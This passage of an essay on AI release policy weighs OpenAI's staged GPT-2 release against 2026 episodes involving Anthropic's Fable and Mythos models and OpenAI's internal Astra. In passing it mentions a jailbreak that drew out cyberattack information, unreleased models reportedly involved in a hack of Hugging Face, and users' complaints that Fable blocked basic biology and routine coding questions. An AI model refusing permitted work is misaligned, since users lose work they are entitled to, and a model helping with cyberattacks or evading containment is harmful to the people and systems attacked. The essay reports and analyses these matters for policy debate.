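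On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" because of one narrow jailbreak. The technique Anthropic had reviewed revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

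Accounts of the government's reasons differ. Anthropic said the order gave no details. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a timeline from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the order to Amazon researchers who had used Fable 5 to get information about conducting a cyberattack. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* says the concern was that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Better classifiers could help with the first problem, but the second would be a failure to control who had access to the model.

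The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, and some users then complained that Fable blocked basic biology questions and routine coding. The episode is the strongest evidence so far that a hosted model can be recalled from a vast number of users within a day. It also means that a developer that hosts its own model may not be the only one deciding who can use it. The June order would have achieved far less if the model's weights had already been public.

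By November, organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). These programmes closely resemble the shared vetting that OpenAI's report recommended in 2019.

Commercial motives are hard to separate from safety here as well. Fable's classifiers also screen for distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic says it is concerned that developers in authoritarian countries could release a copy without safeguards, but blocking distillation also protects the company from competitors.

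### Models that stay inside the company

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that releasing Astra required stronger safeguards.

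When OpenAI developed GPT-2, it worried about how other people would use the model. By 2026, it was also guarding against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Withholding a model from the public only partly addresses that risk. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards to contain models during research, to test and monitor them when staff use them, and to prevent misuse after release. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from one of these stages to the next.

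Some staff doubt that the last stage is still possible. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, which is a lot of sources for a news story but not a measure of how many staff agree. Some employees wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees who knew about the risks also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

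Keeping models for internal use would return developers to the fully closed end of Solaiman's gradient, with the concentration of power she warned about. It might also be unsafe. Mills reported that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility started in training. It added that it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly.

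### Who can actually use a released model?

Solaiman came to think her framework was incomplete because it describes what a developer makes available but not whether people can use it. In 2025, she and her colleagues proposed also considering whether people can afford to run a model, whether they have the skills and software to use it, and whether it is useful to them, for example in their own language.

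An open model can still be too expensive to use. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on one's own hardware would require at least $200,000 of specialised chips, even in a compressed form. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, needed about $256,000 of chips. By contrast, anyone with an account could send a million tokens (short pieces of text) to Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $3. The cost of using an open model can fall quickly, because people can rent computing power, other companies can host the model, and developers make smaller versions that run on a personal computer.

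A simple interface also helps people who want to cause harm. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) gave the example of the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump building on 1 January 2025. He had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. She pointed to how easily a person without technical skills could use ChatGPT, rather than to the model's abilities. On this view, a closed model with an easy-to-use app can pose a greater risk of some kinds of misuse than a stronger open model that few people can run.

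Price has also shaped access to Anthropic's models. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens, and Fable 5 cost $10. Anthropic initially included Fable in its subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, it planned to charge subscribers separately until it had enough computing capacity.

Languages are harder to handle because better performance in a less widely used language makes a model useful to people developers had neglected, but also helps attackers who speak that language. Companies often have fewer resources for monitoring misuse in such languages.

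## Was the caution of 2019 justified?

OpenAI's caution was reasonable given what it knew in February 2019, but it turned out to be unnecessary for GPT-2. People who argue about the decision often treat four questions as one: whether the predicted misuse happened, whether the delay achieved anything, what its drawbacks were, and whether OpenAI was acting for safety or for publicity. Most of the misuse did happen, though years later and with much stronger models. The delay worked for a few months, and its direct drawbacks were modest. OpenAI wanted both to prevent harm and to draw attention to how AI researchers publish.

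### Safety or publicity?

François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, called the release an irresponsible publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* (2019). The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton was more careful in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). The big news stories had appeared at the same time as OpenAI's announcement, which he thought OpenAI had probably arranged. He also thought OpenAI habitually promoted immature work through its blog. But he found it plausible that the staff were genuinely worried by the fake articles their model wrote.

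Journalists had also seen the full model before researchers could. In a post quoted in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, Matt Gardner, who works on language processing, complained that no researcher he knew of had been shown it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that this made it hard to tell how advanced or dangerous GPT-2 was, because OpenAI had published only a list of general risks. OpenAI's Jack Clark had written the day after the announcement that part of the idea was to have a public debate and find better approaches, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI went to journalists first.

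The best evidence on motive comes from Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, for which he interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. OpenAI's staff had been trying out GPT-2 for months, and people had told them not to release it before the US midterm elections of November 2018. One senior member of OpenAI remembered being in an airport that winter, generating fake news about Theresa May, and being startled by how good the model had become. They also said OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly because of possible misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing", a chance to depart from the default. In January 2019, OpenAI had also read a Google post that listed writing realistic long articles as an exciting use of a similar model, and it wanted to frame the debate first.

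These are recollections by people defending their own decision, but someone inventing a purely safety-minded motive would probably not have mentioned the symbolism. A symbolic act needs an audience, so the motives of safety and publicity partly overlap. Shevlane adds that a laboratory can't easily warn that its model does something new and dangerous without also claiming credit for building something new.

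When a reader suggested that OpenAI had only wanted to start a discussion and buy a little time, Lipton replied that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion. My criticism is milder. The discussion did happen, but OpenAI began it with very little analysis of the risks.

### Was GPT-2 different enough to withhold?

Lipton thought GPT-2 was good but ordinary work, of a kind that any of tens of laboratories might produce within a month or two. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), judged that no sample was good enough for direct misuse. OpenAI's featured sample was a story about English-speaking unicorns, which GPT-2 described as having four horns, and Zhang pointed out that a nonsensical opening makes nonsense in the continuation harder to notice. He later corrected part of his article because the unselected samples were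 closer in quality to the selected ones than he had first thought.

Eric Zelikman replied with test results in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). GPT-2 scored 8.6 on LAMBADA, a test in which predicting the next word requires understanding a long passage. Lower scores are better, and the best earlier system had scored 99, while people score roughly 1 to 2. But on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 improved the best score from 18.3 to 17.5, and one researcher joked on Twitter that this gain of 0.8 must be what made it dangerous.

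Both comparisons are accurate. LAMBADA seems more relevant to the fear of fake articles, because an article has to stay coherent over several paragraphs. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, similarly thought that GPT-2 contained no real algorithmic advance but that OpenAI had shown people something qualitatively new.

### What did the delay achieve?

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, expected the delay to last at least a couple of months and estimated that copying the model would cost about $100,000. Shevlane estimates that the delay lasted somewhat longer, with about four to seven months passing before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. He calls the staged release a partial success.

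The delay held mostly because other developers cooperated, sometimes for reasons of their own. Nvidia published the code for its larger model but not the weights, and the senior OpenAI member told Shevlane that Nvidia was avoiding bad publicity. Salesforce did not cooperate, and in September 2019 it published CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that let users specify the kind of text they wanted. Some researchers had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful for malicious purposes, so CTRL was arguably the more worrying model.

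Google's cloud computing team also made the delay less effective by giving free computing power to both student teams that copied GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, told Shevlane that Google wanted to show how easily its chips could train such models. The Google team asked the Brown students to publish quietly.

Clark later suspected that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it. Connor Leahy similarly told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, which made copying it more attractive. But Google and Nvidia had hardware to sell and would have wanted people to train large language models anyway.

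The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. OpenAI and its partners did useful research, building detectors, surveying readers and studying extremist uses. Howard had hoped for time to prepare for wide availability, but it's much harder to point to any institution that was better defended against machine-written text in November than in February.

### What did it cost?

Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, argued that withholding GPT-2 hurt students and academics with the fewest resources while doing little to stop malicious copying. Howard had the same worry, because a government planning a disinformation campaign could find $100,000, whereas a small organisation trying to understand or counter one might not. He thought broad access would produce better defences but disliked releasing a new threat without warning, and wrote that he did not know which choice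 was right.

Rowan Zellers, lead author of the Grover fake-news model, told Shevlane that the biggest danger was not releasing such models, because researchers would have no way to counter the better ones that attackers would build. He gave the largest Grover model to researchers who emailed him, after doing little more than searching the web for their names. This served researchers better than OpenAI's contracts, but it was much less secure.

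OpenAI only partly met this objection by sharing GPT-2 with trusted partners. Lawfare credited the sharing with reducing closed publication's tendency to favour large institutions over small ones. But OpenAI named only four partner institutions, and most researchers had to wait for the public releases. They could read the paper and study the smaller models in the meantime, so their direct loss was several months of access to the larger ones.

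EFF feared that OpenAI would do greater harm by making it respectable to withhold research, because other laboratories might then do so for worse reasons. Private laboratories already had reasons to keep their work secret, and a culture of openness was one of the few pressures on them to publish. Companies did become more secretive, but they also had commercial motives, so it is impossible to say how much OpenAI's example contributed.

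Zhang objected that secrecy was the wrong defence against a technology that can deceive people. He argued that Photoshop did little damage because everyone knows that people edit photographs. Zelikman replied that people can't simply learn to distrust writing, because they use it to tell each other almost everything. If fake accounts could write convincingly, websites might have to verify every user's identity, or people might retreat into small circles they already trust. Zhang did accept that a short delay might make sense for a particularly dangerous technology, provided OpenAI named a release date.

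Some defenders cared less about GPT-2 than about its successors. Zelikman wanted researchers to debate release over a low-stakes case before a harder one came along. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, told Leahy that releasing GPT-2 would do little harm, but that respecting OpenAI's caution would help establish a useful norm. This argument persuaded Leahy, although warnings about disinformation had not. I find it the strongest defence of the decision, but practising on a fairly harmless model could make people take the next warning less seriously.

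### Did the predicted misuse come?

OpenAI found almost no misuse in 2019, but it mainly watched public websites and forums. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential attackers into people with few skills, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as those working for governments. The first two groups are often easier to observe. OpenAI could not devote significant resources to monitoring the third, although it knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

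Evidence of GPT-2's misuse may be scarce because the model was too weak to be worth misusing, because the delay kept it from attackers, or because they used it without anyone noticing. The delay can't explain the scarcity after November 2019, when anyone could download the full model. For most attackers, the model's weakness seems the most likely explanation. Solaiman and colleagues thought it was still difficult to make a language model produce consistently convincing messages without a person checking them.

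However, GPT-2 could do some damage in the right setting. Zelikman had worried most about astroturfing, or faking public support for a cause. Fake comments to a US regulator about internet rules had been recognizable because they used almost the same format, and he expected language models to remove that weakness.

Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tested this in October 2019 and described the result in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*. He fine-tuned GPT-2 on earlier public comments about Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. He then used a program to submit 1,001 generated comments to a government consultation on changes to Medicaid in Idaho, where they made up 55% of the 1,810 comments received. When Weiss asked 108 people to tell generated comments from human ones, they were right about half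 the time, no better than guessing. He then withdrew the generated comments from the consultation.

Weiss's experiment is good evidence that OpenAI's worry was realistic. But short comments suit a model that becomes incoherent over longer passages, and Weiss was a researcher rather than an attacker. He also ran the experiment before OpenAI released the full model. If the smaller versions were already good enough to flood a consultation, withholding the largest one offered little protection against this kind of misuse.

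Clear evidence of real propaganda made with language models came later. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. After the site began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to help produce its articles in September 2023, it published more of them, on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, these articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

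This is very close to "misleading news articles", the first item on OpenAI's February 2019 list, but the propagandists used a much stronger model four years later. The case shows that OpenAI had identified a real danger. To show that GPT-2 needed to be withheld, we would need evidence that the delay stopped people from doing serious harm with it in 2019.

### How people judged the decision later

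In *Import AI 375*, a 2024 issue of his newsletter, Clark concluded that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with far better systems, much later, and with less serious effects so far than he had expected. The most disruptive use, which OpenAI had not listed, was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money.

He thought OpenAI had gone wrong by imagining what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Few groups have that much skill, and misuse spread only once simple interfaces such as ChatGPT appeared. He also regretted that OpenAI had run so few experiments. It had studied fake news articles but had never tested, for example, whether GPT-2 helped people impersonate others.

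By then Clark worked at Anthropic, and the experience had made him wary of ambitious AI policy. He was uneasy about licences for developing AI and rules that would make large open models harder to release, because governments rarely give back powers. He preferred a few measures that would be useful in any future, such as having governments monitor AI's abilities and effects, which OpenAI had already recommended in its GPT-2 announcement.

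Clark also argued that controlling GPT-2 for long would have been hopeless. He put the cost of training it at no more than $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 cost at about $20. This fall in cost is a good argument against trying to control a model permanently, but OpenAI was trying to gain months. Clark's point about timing seems more important, but people who can't predict when a danger will arrive may prepare too late as well as too early.

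OpenAI distanced itself from the decision in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. The company now expected gradual progress and favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them.

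Miles Brundage, who helped plan the GPT-2 release and has since left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said the release foreshadowed iterative deployment, since OpenAI published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that this approach did not depend on expecting a sudden leap. He also worried about the burden of proof, because a company that treats concerns as alarmist until someone produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger will keep releasing models in the meantime.

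The record mostly supports Brundage. OpenAI's announcement was about spam, impersonation and fake news, and its staff told Shevlane that they expected rapid, continuing progress, which is different from a leap. But OpenAI was right that GPT-2 was partly practice for later systems. And Brundage's description fits the release from May 2019 onwards better than the February decision, which included no plan for further steps.

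Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, questioned the new policy rather than the 2019 decision. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases systems often and changes little each time. If a new system differs greatly from the last one, experience with the old one is a poor guide. He did not think OpenAI had shown that its new standards were better than its earlier ones.

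The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), agreed with iterative deployment for the models of the time, but thought OpenAI was drawing the wrong lesson from GPT-2. He argued that nobody knew in 2019 what would happen if everyone had the full model, and that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, because nothing happened. In his view, the point of releasing a system gradually is to learn what it will do while you can still turn it off.

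That last point fits ChatGPT better than GPT-2, whose published weights OpenAI could not recall. Mowshowitz himself says a developer can move faster when it keeps control of the model. He also thinks iterative deployment is worthwhile only if the developer uses it partly to work out when to stop, and OpenAI had set no stopping point for GPT-2.

Scott Alexander had made a different objection two years earlier, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). OpenAI had argued that gradual releases give society time to adapt. Alexander wrote that if OpenAI really believed this, it would release one system, then wait to release another until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could from the first. Instead, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within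 months.

No developer could fully meet Alexander's standard, because nobody can say when a society has finished adapting. GPT-2's staged release, with about three months between steps, would have failed it too. But OpenAI at least used those months to study each model before releasing one roughly two to three times its size, and it published what it found.

Alexander also considered the reply that a careful laboratory should stay ahead now and slow down later, when systems are more dangerous and safety research is more useful. By that reasoning, OpenAI's caution in 2019 came too early. Alexander was sceptical because competitors had quickly caught up with each leader, and because the plan relies on companies behaving better once more money is at stake.

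### GPT-2 as a false alarm in 2026

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026, some critics cited GPT-2 as an earlier false alarm. The comparison has some force, because OpenAI and Anthropic each warned that their own model was dangerous, stood to gain if people believed it was powerful, and kept it from most of the outsiders who might have checked.

But in February 2019 OpenAI had only some impressive samples and a list of possible misuses, whereas Anthropic had thousands of serious software flaws that Mythos had found, each of which the software's maintainers could check. Generated propaganda also does harm only if it changes what people believe or do, and GPT-2's articles barely moved readers' opinions. Attackers can exploit a flaw in an operating system without persuading anybody. Defenders could also use the delay to repair the flaws.

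The outcome of GPT-2's release is weak evidence about Mythos because it is one case, from another company, involving a model with a tiny fraction of the abilities. It still gives people good reason to ask a developer for tests instead of a list of fears, and to doubt the developer's predictions about when harm will arrive and how bad it will be. Mowshowitz warned in 2025 that while AI is improving exponentially, people who wait for visible harm to avoid reacting too early will react too late, and his warning applies here too.
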